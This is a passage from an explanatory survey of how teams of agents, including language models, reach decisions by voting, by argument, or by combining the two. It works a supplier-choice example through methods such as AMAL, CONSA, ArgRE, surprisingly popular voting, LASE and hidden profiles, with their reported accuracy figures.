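Now suppose the delays affect only large orders. Agent 5 finds that every late delivery was large and sees no sign of a repair. Agents 1, 2 and 3 check their own orders, find that all were small, and retract the claim that A would deliver this order on time. Agent 2 then proposes giving the large order to B and keeping A for small ones. Nobody had listed this plan, which uses the evidence on both small and large orders. All five agents accept it.

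The teams in both versions cast identical ballots at the start and would cast different ones at the end. Any sensible voting rule would then choose correctly, because the agents agree. But if the agents had found nothing on file, neither side would have had a reason to change its position. Hitchcock and colleagues require unanimity, so their dialogue would end with no decision. Walton and colleagues suggest a majority vote for groups that run out of time, which would return the team to the three-to-two vote for A.

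### AMAL: arguing from past cases

Dung's framework takes the arguments and attacks as given, but a working system has to produce them and judge which of two conflicting arguments is better. *Learning and Joint Deliberation through Argumentation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ontañón and Plaza, 2007) presents AMAL, which does both using past cases. Each agent has a private collection of cases, each describing a situation and its outcome, and predicts the outcome of a new situation from similar cases.

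An agent opens with a justified prediction, which states the outcome it expects and the features of the new situation that led it to the cases it used. In a toy example, an agent has four cases of people at a street crossing. In both cases with a red light, the right action was to wait, whether or not cars were passing. The agent therefore argues "wait, because the light is red" and does not mention the cars.

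Other agents can object with a counterargument or a counterexample. A counterargument gives a more specific reason for a different outcome. For example, if one agent argues "walk, because no cars are passing", another can reply "wait, because no cars are passing and the light is red". A counterexample is a past case that contradicts the argument. An agent looks for a counterexample only if it finds no counterargument.

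To judge an argument, an agent counts the cases in its collection that fit the stated reason. Let Y be the number that had the predicted outcome and N the number that did not. The agent's confidence in the argument is

$$C = \frac{Y}{1+Y+N}$$

Three supporting cases and one counterexample give 3/5, or 0.6. The 1 in the denominator keeps the score low for arguments with little evidence. A single supporting case with no counterexamples scores 0.5, while nine score 0.9. The team can also compute a joint confidence by adding up every agent's Y and N. Agents reveal only these two counts, so they can keep the cases private.

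The discussion then runs as follows:

1. Every agent sends its justified prediction to the others, and the first agent receives a token that gives it the right to object.
2. The agent with the token looks for objections to every prediction that differs from its own. It sends the one aimed at the prediction with the lowest joint confidence, which is probably the easiest to overturn.
3. If the objection is a counterargument, the sender also compares it with its own current argument and adopts it if it scores higher on the sender's cases.
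4. An agent that receives a counterargument scores it on its own cases and switches if it beats the agent's current argument. An agent that receives a counterexample adds it to its collection and makes a new prediction.
5. The token passes to the next agent. Discussion ends when all agents agree, or when the token has gone all the way round without an objection.
6. If they still disagree, the team holds a weighted vote. Each outcome receives the sum of the joint confidences of the arguments for it, and the highest total wins.

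In an example from Ontañón and Plaza, three agents classify a marine sponge and give three different answers, so a plurality vote would tie. Agent 1 sends agent 3 a counterexample, and agent 3 switches to agent 1's answer. Agent 2 then sends agent 3 a counterargument, but it scores too low on agent 3's cases to make agent 3 switch again. Agent 3 replies with a counterargument that scores higher than agent 2's own argument, so agent 2 switches and all three agree.

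The rules can lead an agent to reject a correct argument when only other agents hold the evidence for it. Suppose supplier A still delivers large orders late, and the agents must predict whether a large order from A will arrive on time. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each have four small orders from A, all on time, and agents 4 and 5 each have two large orders, all late. Agent 1 predicts "on time, because the supplier is A", with a confidence of 4/5 on its own cases. Agent 4 replies "late, because the supplier is A and the order is large". Agent 1 has never placed a large order with A, so agent 4's argument scores 0/(1+0+0) = 0 on agent 1's cases, and agent 1 rejects it.

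If no agent changes its answer, the weighted vote still gives the wrong result. Across all five collections, 12 cases support the "on time" argument and 4 contradict it, for a joint confidence of 12/17, or 0.71. The "late" argument has four supporting cases and no counterexamples, for a joint confidence of 0.80. But three agents support the first and two the second, so "on time" wins by 2.12 to 1.60. A counterexample would avoid this, because agent 1 would have to add a late order to its own collection, but the rules make an agent send a counterargument instead whenever it can find one.

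### How well AMAL did

Ontañón and Plaza tested AMAL on 280 marine sponges in 3 classes and 307 soybean cases in 19 classes. They split the training data among five agents without overlap and had groups of two to five agents classify new cases. Each result is an average over five runs of ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves in turn as the test set.

Two agents classified sponges correctly 87.57% of the time when they argued and 86.57% when they voted, compared with 80.07% for single agents. Voting therefore improved on a single agent by 6.5 points, and argument added one more point, or about three sponges in 280. The gain from argument was larger on the soybean task. Ontañón and Plaza attribute this to the task needing more data than one agent has.

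In their other AMAL paper, Ontañón and Plaza used the same data sets. AMAL differs from a majority vote in both its discussion and its confidence weights, so they also tested a weighted vote without prior discussion.

| Data and agents | One agent | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no discussion | Discussion, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponges, 2 agents | 81.28% | 82.21% | 88.42% | 88.64% |
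| Sponges, 5 agents | 81.28% | 89.79% | 91.21% | 91.43% |
| Soybean, 2 agents | 60.59% | 61.04% | 66.77% | 70.62% |
| Soybean, 5 agents | 60.59% | 75.18% | 77.85% | 81.43% |

The figures for two agents on sponges differ from those in the first paper, most of all for voting. Two agents that disagree have no majority, so differences in how the experiments broke ties may explain some of the gap.

On sponges, the weights account for nearly all of the gain over a majority vote. Discussion adds 0.22 points, less than one of the 280 sponges, which could easily be chance. On soybean it adds 3.6 to 3.9 points, or 11 to 12 of the 307 cases, which is harder to attribute to chance. Discussion thus appears to help mainly when each agent alone knows too little, as its advocates would expect.

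With five agents, the agents also changed their predictions more often on soybean (47% of the time) than on sponges (20%). On sponges, about half of the changes came from step 3, in which an agent tries to refute a teammate and finds a better argument for itself, and only about one in eight followed a counterexample, compared with about one in three on soybean. Much of the benefit therefore came from agents re-examining evidence they already had.

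Five agents agreed from the start on 51% of the sponges and reached agreement by discussion on another 42%, leaving 8% for the final vote. They needed the vote 37% of the time on soybean. Discussions were usually short, averaging 2.5 rounds on sponges and 5.3 on soybean, but one soybean discussion ran for 141 rounds.

Agents also learned from arguing. In a separate experiment, Ontañón and Plaza let agents keep the counterexamples they received. On the soybean dataset, an agent that did so ended with about 87 cases instead of 55, and its accuracy working alone was 70.62% instead of 59.93%. Agents that only exchange votes cannot learn from one another in this way.

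The results support the case for deliberation, but only for a narrow kind of team. Every problem had one correct answer, and all the agents used the same method and shared the same goal. The experimenters also divided the cases without regard to what they showed, so each agent had a small but fair sample. In the supplier case, the evidence is divided unevenly, and the agents' samples mislead them in opposite directions. Advocates expect the most from argument in such cases, but AMAL's scoring rule may also fail there. Neither experiment compared the team with a single program that had all the cases, so the results don't show how much accuracy the team lost by arguing instead of pooling its data. AMAL's agents can also count the cases that fit a reason. A language model usually has no such collection to count, so its stated confidence isn't based on the same kind of evidence, and whether debating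 models correct one another needs to be studied separately.

### CONSA: improving a teammate's argument

Agents can gain from giving reasons even when they agree. Tambe and Jung (1999), in *The Benefits of Arguing in a Team*, present CONSA, a system for teams whose members come into conflict while carrying out a joint task. Their test cases come from simulations of helicopter missions and robot soccer, which they describe in *Towards conflict resolution in agent teams via argumentation*.

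An argument in CONSA consists of a claim, the data behind it, a rule that leads from the data to the claim, and a strength of high, medium or low. A soccer player might claim that the ball is a threat because it is 30 metres from the team's goal and a ball within 35 metres is very likely a threat. A teammate that receives an argument compares it with its own beliefs. If they conflict and the teammate's claim is stronger, the teammate rejects the argument and replies with its reasons. If they agree but the teammate has better support for the claim, it sends that support, a move that Tambe and Jung call "improve support".

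In one case, two helicopter scouts have finished searching an area. The first reports that the search is complete and names the closest enemy unit it saw. The second agrees that the search is complete but adds that it saw a closer unit. In a vote on whether the search was complete, both scouts would have voted yes, and the rest of the team would not have learned about the closer unit.

Another case shows how one agent can be right when the rest of its team is wrong. A commander radios each helicopter its position, but one message gets lost. Thinking everyone is ready, the commander proposes to move on. The pilot without a position objects, and CONSA rates the objection as strong because agents count as experts on their own part of the task. The commander gives way. The other pilots had no sign that anything was wrong, so in a vote they would presumably have outvoted the pilot without a position.

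CONSA makes settling a conflict a goal of the whole team, so the members must keep one another informed. For example, if enemy vehicles appear while two pilots are discussing their positions, the pilot that sees them first ends the discussion and must tell the other why. Agents may also skip the argument. If two soccer defenders disagree about whether the ball is a threat, each acts on its own belief, because the opponents could score before the defenders settled the disagreement.

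Tambe and Jung report that CONSA handled four such cases and four surprise variations as they intended. They describe this evaluation as preliminary and qualitative. It shows that the moves work in a running system, but does not compare the outcomes with those of a vote or estimate how often arguing helps.

### ArgRE: attack graphs for language models

Software agents in the 1990s and 2000s had to build arguments from hand-written rules or stored cases, whereas language models can write them in plain English. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines language models with Dung's graphs to draw up the requirements for a software system. Five agents each argue for one quality: safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, or legal and ethical responsibility. They propose requirements, criticize one another's proposals and refine them for up to three rounds. A program then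 turns the record into an attack graph, in which a critique attacks the proposal it criticizes, and a refinement attacks both the version it replaces and the critique it answers. The grounded or preferred extension determines which requirements survive.

In their worked example, the agents design the part of a self-driving car that combines data from its sensors. The safety agent wants up to 500 milliseconds for a thorough check, but the efficiency agent objects that the car must plan its next move every 30 milliseconds. After two refinements, they settle on a fast check that covers at least 99% of cases within 30 milliseconds, a parallel check for anomalies that takes up to 500 milliseconds, and a fallback that keeps the car planning. Neither agent initially proposed this design, and averaging the two numbers would have met neither agent's requirement.

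Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five projects, including a cash machine and a library system. Evaluators rated its justifications for decisions 4.32 on average, compared with 3.07 when a model merged the proposals without an attack graph. The final requirements preserved the meaning of the agents' original ones about equally well with or without the graph. The graph therefore made decisions easier to explain, which is valuable where auditors must check them, but these results do not show that the decisions were better. The explanation was still incomplete, since the system's measure of how fully a reader can trace its requirements averaged only 40.9%.

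In the worked example, the grounded extension oddly includes both the final design and the original proposal to allow 500 milliseconds, which the agents had abandoned. The first refinement attacks the original proposal, but the second refinement defeats the first. The efficiency agent's critique is also defeated by its own later acceptance of the final design, so no surviving argument attacks the original. ArgRE later removes the duplication by merging related requirements and keeping the old proposal only as a record of where the final design came from. If every new version attacked all earlier versions, not just the latest, the abandoned proposal would have stayed out of the accepted set.

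## The case for combining votes and arguments

Discussion lets agents share their reasons but may not end in a decision. A vote always does, though it leaves the reasons out. Advocates of combining the two think a team can avoid both problems. The team can put more information on each ballot, vote on the reasons for a choice, discuss before voting, or discuss only when the first answers look doubtful. These combinations also require more of the agents, which may need to predict one another's votes or recognize when they are likely to be wrong.

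### Asking agents to predict the vote

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each voter to give an answer and to predict what share of the voters will give each answer. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

Their main example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them, and those who know about Harrisburg expect most people to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a lot of yes votes. Fewer people vote yes than predicted, so "no" wins even though most people voted yes.

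Prelec and colleagues also work out an idealized version with numbers. Suppose the voters start with odds of 7 to 5 in favour of yes. They know that 20 people in 21 would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 2 in 3 would say yes if it weren't. Each voter treats its own opinion as one more piece of evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, so a yes voter's confidence is

$$\frac{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}}{\frac{7}{12}\cdot\frac{20}{21}+\frac{5}{12}\cdot\frac{2}{3}}=\frac{2}{3}$$

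This yes voter predicts that 2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7 of voters will say yes. By the same calculation, a no voter is 5/6 confident in no and predicts that 5/7 will say yes. Philadelphia is not the capital, so two thirds of the voters say yes, but the average prediction across all voters is 81%.

They compare this with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

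| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of yes before anyone votes | 7 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Share who would say yes if it were true | 95% | 67% |
| Share who would say yes if it were false | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

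The two questions produce the same votes with the same confidence but have different correct answers, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong. Ordinary ballots had the same problem in the two versions of the supplier case. In the capitals example, the predictions differ between the two questions, which makes it possible to distinguish them.

Votes and predictions may not identify the better supplier. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 expect 90% of the team to choose A, while agents 4 and 5, who know about the late deliveries, expect 70%. The average prediction is 82%, but A gets only 60% of the votes, so B wins. That is correct if A still delivers large orders late. But if A has fixed the fault and no agent has heard about it, the agents vote and predict as before, and B wins wrongly. Prelec and colleagues prove only that the method selects the answer that best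 fits the voters' evidence, and their proof is for large crowds, not teams of five.

In their experiments, people answered 490 yes-or-no questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where voters also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The gain was largest for state capitals (48% fewer errors than a majority vote) and much smaller for general knowledge (14%), where voters mostly predicted a nearly even split.

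An average art professional has a 30% chance of recognizing that a $100,000 work is worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote among the professionals gets it right only 10% of the time. The majority does worse because the professionals all know that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts this shared belief once for every voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrects for this by in effect lowering the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%.

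The rule is harder to use when there are many options. If agents rank the options, each agent would have to predict how often every possible ranking will appear, as *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) points out. Three suppliers can be ranked in six ways, and five suppliers in 120. An agent can also cheat by predicting few votes for the option it wants, which makes that option look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest scoring the predictions for accuracy to reward honesty.

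### Weighting language models by how often they agree

A team of language models can estimate one another's votes from the record instead of asking for predictions. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, developed two rules of this kind. Optimal Weight extends the log-odds weights for two options to any number of options. If there are K options and an agent is right with probability x, its vote gets a weight of

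$$w = \log\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

An agent that is right 90% of the time has 5.4 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time when there are two options, but only 2.2 times the weight when there are four. With four options, agents that make independent mistakes seldom pick the same one of the three wrong answers, so agreement between two weak agents is better evidence than it would be with two options.

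The team needs to know each agent's accuracy to use these weights, but it often has no answer key for measuring accuracy. Inverse Surprising Popularity needs only the agents' answers to many earlier questions. It relies on accurate agents agreeing with one another more often than inaccurate ones do, which holds if agents err independently and do better than chance.

In an example from Ai and colleagues, four agents answer yes-or-no questions. Agents 1 and 2 are always right, and agents 3 and 4 are right half the time. In their past answers, agents 1 and 2 always agree, while every other pair agrees half the time. On a new question, agents 1 and 2 say yes and agents 3 and 4 say no, so a majority vote ties.

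The rule uses the record to estimate how many yes votes to expect if each agent's colleagues had given the opposite answers. If agent 2 had said no, agent 1 would never have said yes. If agent 3 or agent 4 had answered differently, agent 1 would still have said yes half the time. The average for agent 1 is (0 + ½ + ½)/3 = 1/3, and agent 2 gets the same. Agents 3 and 4 get ½ each. These add up to 5/3 expected yes votes. Yes wins because the actual number, 2, is higher.

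The original surprisingly popular rule bases the expected votes on the answers the colleagues actually gave. Agent 1's expected "yes" vote is then (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3, the expected number of "yes" votes rises to 7/3, and "no" wins. The rule discounts the agreement between agents 1 and 2 because it was predictable, but it was predictable only because both agents are accurate. Over all the questions these four agents might face, the original rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote with random tie-breaks and 100% for the inverse rule.

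Ai and colleagues prove that the correct answer's expected lead is at least as large under the inverse rule as under a majority vote, which in turn gives at least as large a lead as the original rule. A larger expected lead does not guarantee more correct decisions, but the three rules ranked in the same order in their simulations. They think the original rule does badly because language models share fewer systematic misconceptions than human crowds. Their method also shuffles the options before the agents answer, so no label is a more obvious choice than another and the original rule has no common bias to correct.

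They then tested the rules on four models from different families, using three tasks: choosing the better of two answers (UltraFeedback), answering multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), and predicting which mothers will drop out of a telephone health programme (ARMMAN). For Optimal Weight, they estimated each model's accuracy from how often the models agreed with one another.

| | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated accuracies | Best single model |
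|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains over a majority vote are 0.5 to 1.5 points, and the arithmetic takes seconds. On MMLU, the best single model still beat every way of combining the four models, but a team without an answer key would not know which one that was.

Both rules assume that agents err independently once the correct answer is fixed. If two agents run on the same model and share its mistakes, they will agree often, and both rules will count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Ai and colleagues tested this by pooling eight models, two from each family, and still beat a majority vote by 0.4 to 2.2 points. But on the MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong answer, a majority vote was right 17.2% of the time and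 Optimal Weight 24.8%. On the three quarters of these questions that Optimal Weight got wrong, the team still needed a reason to doubt the popular answer.

### Voting on the reasons

A team can combine reasons and votes by voting on each reason separately. Suppose a company will accept a new supplier only if it is reliable and affordable, and three agents judge it as follows.

| Agent | Reliable? | Affordable? | Accept it? |
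|---|---|---|---|
| X | yes | yes | yes |
| Y | yes | no | no |
| Z | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A majority thinks the supplier is reliable and a majority thinks it is affordable, but a majority would reject it. The team's judgments are therefore inconsistent, even though each agent's are consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls its general form the discursive dilemma.

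The team rejects the supplier if it counts votes only on the final question, but accepts the supplier if it counts votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion from them. Both procedures give a definite answer, and voting on the reasons also gives a manager two findings to check. But voting on the reasons can impose a decision that nobody supports. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so all three reject the plan. Yet a majority accepts each point, so voting on the points would approve it.

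List and Pettit prove that no voting rule can remove the problem. When questions are connected as they are here, no rule can accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, treat the agents alike, decide every question in the same way, and still always return a complete and consistent set of answers.

The dilemma is also fairly common in theory. With three agents and two reasons, it arises in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of judgments. According to List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, its share of combinations approaches a quarter as the group grows, if every combination counts equally. Each reason then wins a majority half the time, so both win a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the agents accept both reasons, so a vote on the conclusion nearly always fails.

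The more accurate procedure depends on which mistakes the team wants to avoid. Suppose three agents each judge every point correctly 70% of the time, independently.

| The supplier is really | Votes on the reasons are right | A vote on the conclusion is right |
|---|---|---|
| reliable and affordable | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| only one of the two | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| neither | 95.3% | 97.7% |

A team that votes on the reasons recognizes a good supplier much more often. An agent rejects a good supplier if it misjudges either reliability or affordability, but a team that votes on each separately can outvote that mistake. Voting on the conclusion is slightly better at rejecting bad suppliers. If all four combinations of reliable and affordable are equally likely, the two procedures are almost equally accurate, at 80.7% for the reasons and 80.9% for the conclusion.

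List also describes how discussion can solve the problem. If Z comes to think the supplier reliable after learning that it has replaced its delivery firm, a majority will accept both points and the supplier. Discussion doesn't always align judgments, and List notes that its success depends on how far apart they are at the start. Voting on reasons also requires the agents to have settled in advance which reasons matter and how they lead to the conclusion. In the five-agent case, the agents would have to agree that "has A repaired the fault?" matters before they could vote on it.

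### Votes on an argument graph

A graph of arguments can supply the options for a vote. In Dung's framework, a graph may have several preferred extensions, each a set of arguments that can be accepted together. The framework has no rule for choosing between them, but agents can choose by voting.

In *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions*, Bernreiter, Maly and colleagues (2024) let each voter approve any arguments they find convincing. The method treats each preferred extension as a consistent viewpoint and measures how well a viewpoint represents a voter by the share of the voter's approved arguments it contains. It then picks a few viewpoints that represent the voters as well as possible.

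Bernreiter and colleagues try this on a Canadian online discussion about electoral reform, using eight arguments for different voting systems and adding the attacks between them by hand. The graph has eight preferred extensions. One combines three arguments for proportional representation with two for the single transferable vote, and for 135 of the 187 voters it contains every argument they approved. Voters can approve conflicting arguments, and fourteen approved both the claim that the current system gives stable government and the claim that proportional representation would reduce policy swings, which attack each other in the graph. Bernreiter and colleagues expect such conflicts because participants in a large discussion rarely read every comment.

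They aim to summarize a debate fairly, so they normally keep several viewpoints, but a team could ask for only one. If the arguments are "choose A, because its recent deliveries arrived on time" and "choose B, because A has delivered late", the graph has two viewpoints, and three approvals to two would choose A. Once an agent adds the repair notice, only the viewpoint in favour of A remains. If an agent instead adds the finding that all the late orders were large, only the viewpoint in favour of B remains. Votes count only when the arguments leave more than one viewpoint, so one agent can still overrule the rest with a decisive fact, or with a false claim that nobody attacks.

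Karanikolas, Bisquert and Kaklamanis (2019), in *A Voting Argumentation Framework*, use arguments to adjust the weight of ballots. Each ballot ranks the options and starts with a weight of 1. A ranking of m options contains m(m−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, and each objection that stands removes the weight of one comparison, which is a third of the ballot's weight when there are three options. In their example, three agents rank three options in a cycle, so majority voting can't pick a winner. After the discussion, the ballots have weights of 2/3, 0 and 1, and the top option on the ballot with a weight of 1 wins.

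On the supplier ballots, the repair notice is an objection to ranking B above A, so agents 4 and 5 keep 2/3 of a vote each. A now wins the Borda count by 6 points to 5.67, where B had won by 7 to 6. The method does less well in the other version of the case, where the finding about large orders is an objection to ranking A above B and reduces agents 1, 2 and 3 to 2/3 of a vote each. A plurality vote is then tied at 2 to 2, even though the finding defeats the only argument for A. If the team also counts the finding against ranking A above C, B wins by 2 to 1. The outcome therefore depends on how many comparisons an objection applies to, and an objection that defeats the whole case for an option reduces a ballot's weight no more than an objection to a detail.

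### Discussing and then voting

The simplest combination is for agents to discuss the question and then vote. AMAL holds a vote if its agents still disagree after a discussion. The discussion lets agents see more of the evidence before they vote, and the vote guarantees a decision.

Discussion can also make a group's vote more coherent, even if the group remains divided. Karanikolas and colleagues cite a study of deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss an issue before giving their opinions. After the discussion, their rankings were closer to being single-peaked, meaning that the options can be put in a line so that each voter likes an option less the farther it is from their favourite. If all rankings have this form, majority preferences cannot run in a cycle.

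A team that debates has to decide when to stop. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a stopping rule for a debate between two language models. The debate ends when the models agree. It also ends if they keep swapping answers, or if both repeat their answers while still disagreeing, because more rounds are unlikely to add information. In those two cases, the system passes the question to a further stage. Using more than two debaters gave similar accuracy but took much more computation.

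Agents that talk before voting may also influence one another for the worse. A team can reduce this risk by collecting votes before the discussion as well as after it. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a procedure in which two models each give an answer and a confidence score before and after they debate. The final decision can draw on all four answers, including a correct one that a model abandoned during the debate.

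The evidence on whether language models vote better after debating is mixed. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compared a majority vote among seven independent answers with a vote among three agents who had debated for two rounds. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems, the vote after debate was 11.6 points less accurate than the vote without it, and 5.2 points less accurate than a single agent. With GPT-4.1 mini on a harder set, the vote after debate was 1.7 points more accurate than the vote without it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because more agents voted without debate than after it, but the Gemini result shows that a team that debates before voting can do worse than a single agent.

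### Discussing only when the first answer looks doubtful

These mixed results arise partly because debate changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, counted both kinds of change on six sets of questions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, debate corrected 19.1% of all answers and turned 14.0% from right to wrong, which raised accuracy from 71.3% to 76.4%. If the team had known in advance which answers debate would correct, and had debated only those, accuracy would have reached 90.4%. Debate also used about four to six times as many tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

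In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), agents debated how the parts of an argument relate to each other. Debating every case improved 249 answers and worsened 236. Debate helped once the system reserved it for the 14% of cases where the deciding agent was least certain. When that agent was confident, most of the changes were for the worse.

A team can vote first and use the size of the majority to decide whether to discuss the question. Suppose five agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently. They split three to two on 44% of questions, and 81% of the majority's mistakes fall on those questions. Discussing only close votes would avoid more than half of the discussions while giving the team a chance to correct most of its errors. But this method fails when the same evidence misleads every agent. In the earlier example where 20% of cases are misleading, only 16% of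 the majority's mistakes fall on three-to-two votes. In the rest, four or all five agents are wrong.

A single agent's confidence takes less compute to measure, but Fan and colleagues found that models often state high confidence in wrong answers. Their system instead makes the agent argue against its own answer and extracts 41 features from the response, such as hedging words and contrasts. It then uses a small neural network, trained on two other sets of questions, to decide whether to hold a debate. Compared with other methods, the system cut token use by up to 92% and raised accuracy by up to 13.5%.

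### LASE: a leader that asks for help

Yoa and colleagues' own system, LASE, measures confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of its final answer. It finds the least probable token in the answer. It also finds the token with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. LASE treats the answer as uncertain if the lowest probability is below one threshold or the highest entropy is above another. The procedure, which rests on theories about when debate can help, then runs as follows:

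1. A leader answers the question alone. If the answer passes the confidence test, LASE returns it and no other agent takes part.
2. Otherwise, a devil's advocate attacks the answer, and the leader revises it.
3. If the revised answer still fails the test, a supporter offers hints, and the leader revises again.
4. If the leader is still uncertain, an expert explains what it may be missing, and the leader gives its final answer.

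The helpers must not give an answer of their own. They supply only arguments, and the leader decides.

| Model and questions | Single agent | Vote of seven | Three agents debate, then vote | LASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 80.0% (0.7k) | 86.4% (5.2k) | 74.8% (11.8k) | 87.2% (1.1k) |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MATH-500 | 73.0% (1.0k) | 73.8% (7.3k) | 73.8% (16.1k) | 74.2% (1.8k) |
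| GPT-4.1 mini, hardest MATH problems | 79.8% (1.6k) | 84.7% (11.7k) | 86.4% (29.1k) | 86.6% (2.6k) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM-Symbolic | 88.4% (0.4k) | 91.2% (2.6k) | 88.6% (5.6k) | 93.4% (0.4k) |

The figures in brackets are average tokens per question, in thousands. LASE is slightly more accurate than the other methods in every row, but on MATH-500 it beats the vote by 0.8 percentage points with Gemini and 0.4 with GPT-4.1 mini, or four and two problems out of 500. The token savings are much less likely to be due to chance. A vote of three would have used less than half as many tokens as a vote of seven, but still more than LASE.

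The number of tokens LASE uses depends on how often the leader is uncertain. With GPT-4.1 mini on MATH-500, one threshold setting sent 22.6% of problems to the helpers. A stricter setting sent 42.8% and raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model, failed the confidence test more often, so LASE used 4.6 times as many tokens as a single agent, compared with 1.8 times for GPT-4.1 mini.

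Yoa and colleagues also ran LASE five times on each MATH-500 problem and took a majority vote, which raised accuracy to 88.0% at about the same cost as the vote of seven. Each answer put to the vote had already survived a confidence test or an argument, so this was the fullest combination of voting and argument in their experiments.

LASE assumes that confidence tracks accuracy. Yoa and colleagues checked this on 2,000 answers. Answers in which every token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for answers whose least probable token was below 0.5. Answers with entropy above 1 were right 30.4% of the time. Confidence does predict accuracy, but about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong, and under LASE those answers are never discussed.

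Yoa and colleagues prove that LASE beats a single agent by at least the product of three numbers: how often the leader is uncertain, how often a helper then offers something useful, and how much that raises the chance of a correct answer. If these were 22.6%, 50% and 20 points, the gain would be at least 2.3 points. The proof assumes that when the helpers offer nothing useful, the leader does no worse on average than if it had kept its first answer. Fan and colleagues' counts of spoiled answers show that this assumption may not hold.

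Yoa and colleagues describe two kinds of error that remain. Sometimes the leader accepts an objection but can't do the mathematics needed to fix its answer. Other times it is confidently wrong and never asks for help. They argue that forcing a discussion would do little good in these cases, because all the agents run on the same model, and the helpers would tend to confirm the leader's mistake.

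## Does voting lose the minority's evidence, and does discussion recover it?

The helpers in LASE read the same problem as the leader, so they can criticize its reasoning but rarely give it new facts. Discussion can add more when agents hold different evidence, though a vote may still be enough. Depending on how the evidence is distributed, the votes may reflect everything the agents know, or so little of it that the agents unanimously pick the worse option.

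### When the ballots carry all the evidence

Suppose five agents must judge whether a supplier is reliable, and each looks at one past order that nobody else has seen. Each order points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others, and each agent votes as its order suggests. Anyone who sees the ballots then knows which way every order pointed. A three-to-two vote for "reliable" gives the same odds as reading all five orders together, so the agents have nothing to gain from talking.

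Ballots lose information when some agents have stronger evidence than others. Suppose three agents must choose between A and B, and each has read three different orders. All of agent 1's orders favour B, while agents 2 and 3 each have two that favour A and one that favours B. A wins the vote two to one, although five of the nine orders favour B. Adding each agent's confidence to its ballot fixes this. Agent 1 is 93% confident in B, and agents 2 and 3 are each 70% confident in A. When each vote is weighted by the log-odds of the agent's confidence, B wins by 2.54 to 1.69. The difference is the weight of one order, which matches B's five-to-four lead in the orders.

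Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, tested whether people decide more accurately through discussion than through confidence-weighted voting. Seven groups of three students watched rapid sequences of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced them. Each student saw a different sequence from the same coin, privately gave an answer and a confidence level, and then discussed the case with the other two. The groups' decisions after discussion were about as accurate as a confidence-weighted vote on their private answers, and both were more accurate than a plain majority vote. Seven groups are too few to rule out a small difference between discussion and weighted voting, but the result fits the theory that when the evidence is independent, a confidence-weighted vote can provide most of the benefit of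 discussion.

### Ten facts and three agents

A hidden profile is a case in which the best option becomes clear only when the team pools its unshared evidence. Suppose three agents choose between A and B based on ten equally important facts. All three know the same four facts for A. Each also knows two facts for B that the others don't.

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b1, b2 | A, by 4 to 2 |
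| Agent 2 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b3, b4 | A, by 4 to 2 |
| Agent 3 | a1, a2, a3, a4 | b5, b6 | A, by 4 to 2 |
| All facts, each counted once | 4 | 6 | B, by 6 to 4 |

All three agents vote for A, so every rule that respects a unanimous vote returns A. A rule that returned B in this hidden profile would also overrule the agents in a case where they are right. If all three knew the same two facts for B, there would be only six facts and A would be better by 4 to 2, but the agents would cast the same three ballots. Surprisingly popular voting fails too, since an option that gets every vote can't be less popular than the agents predicted.

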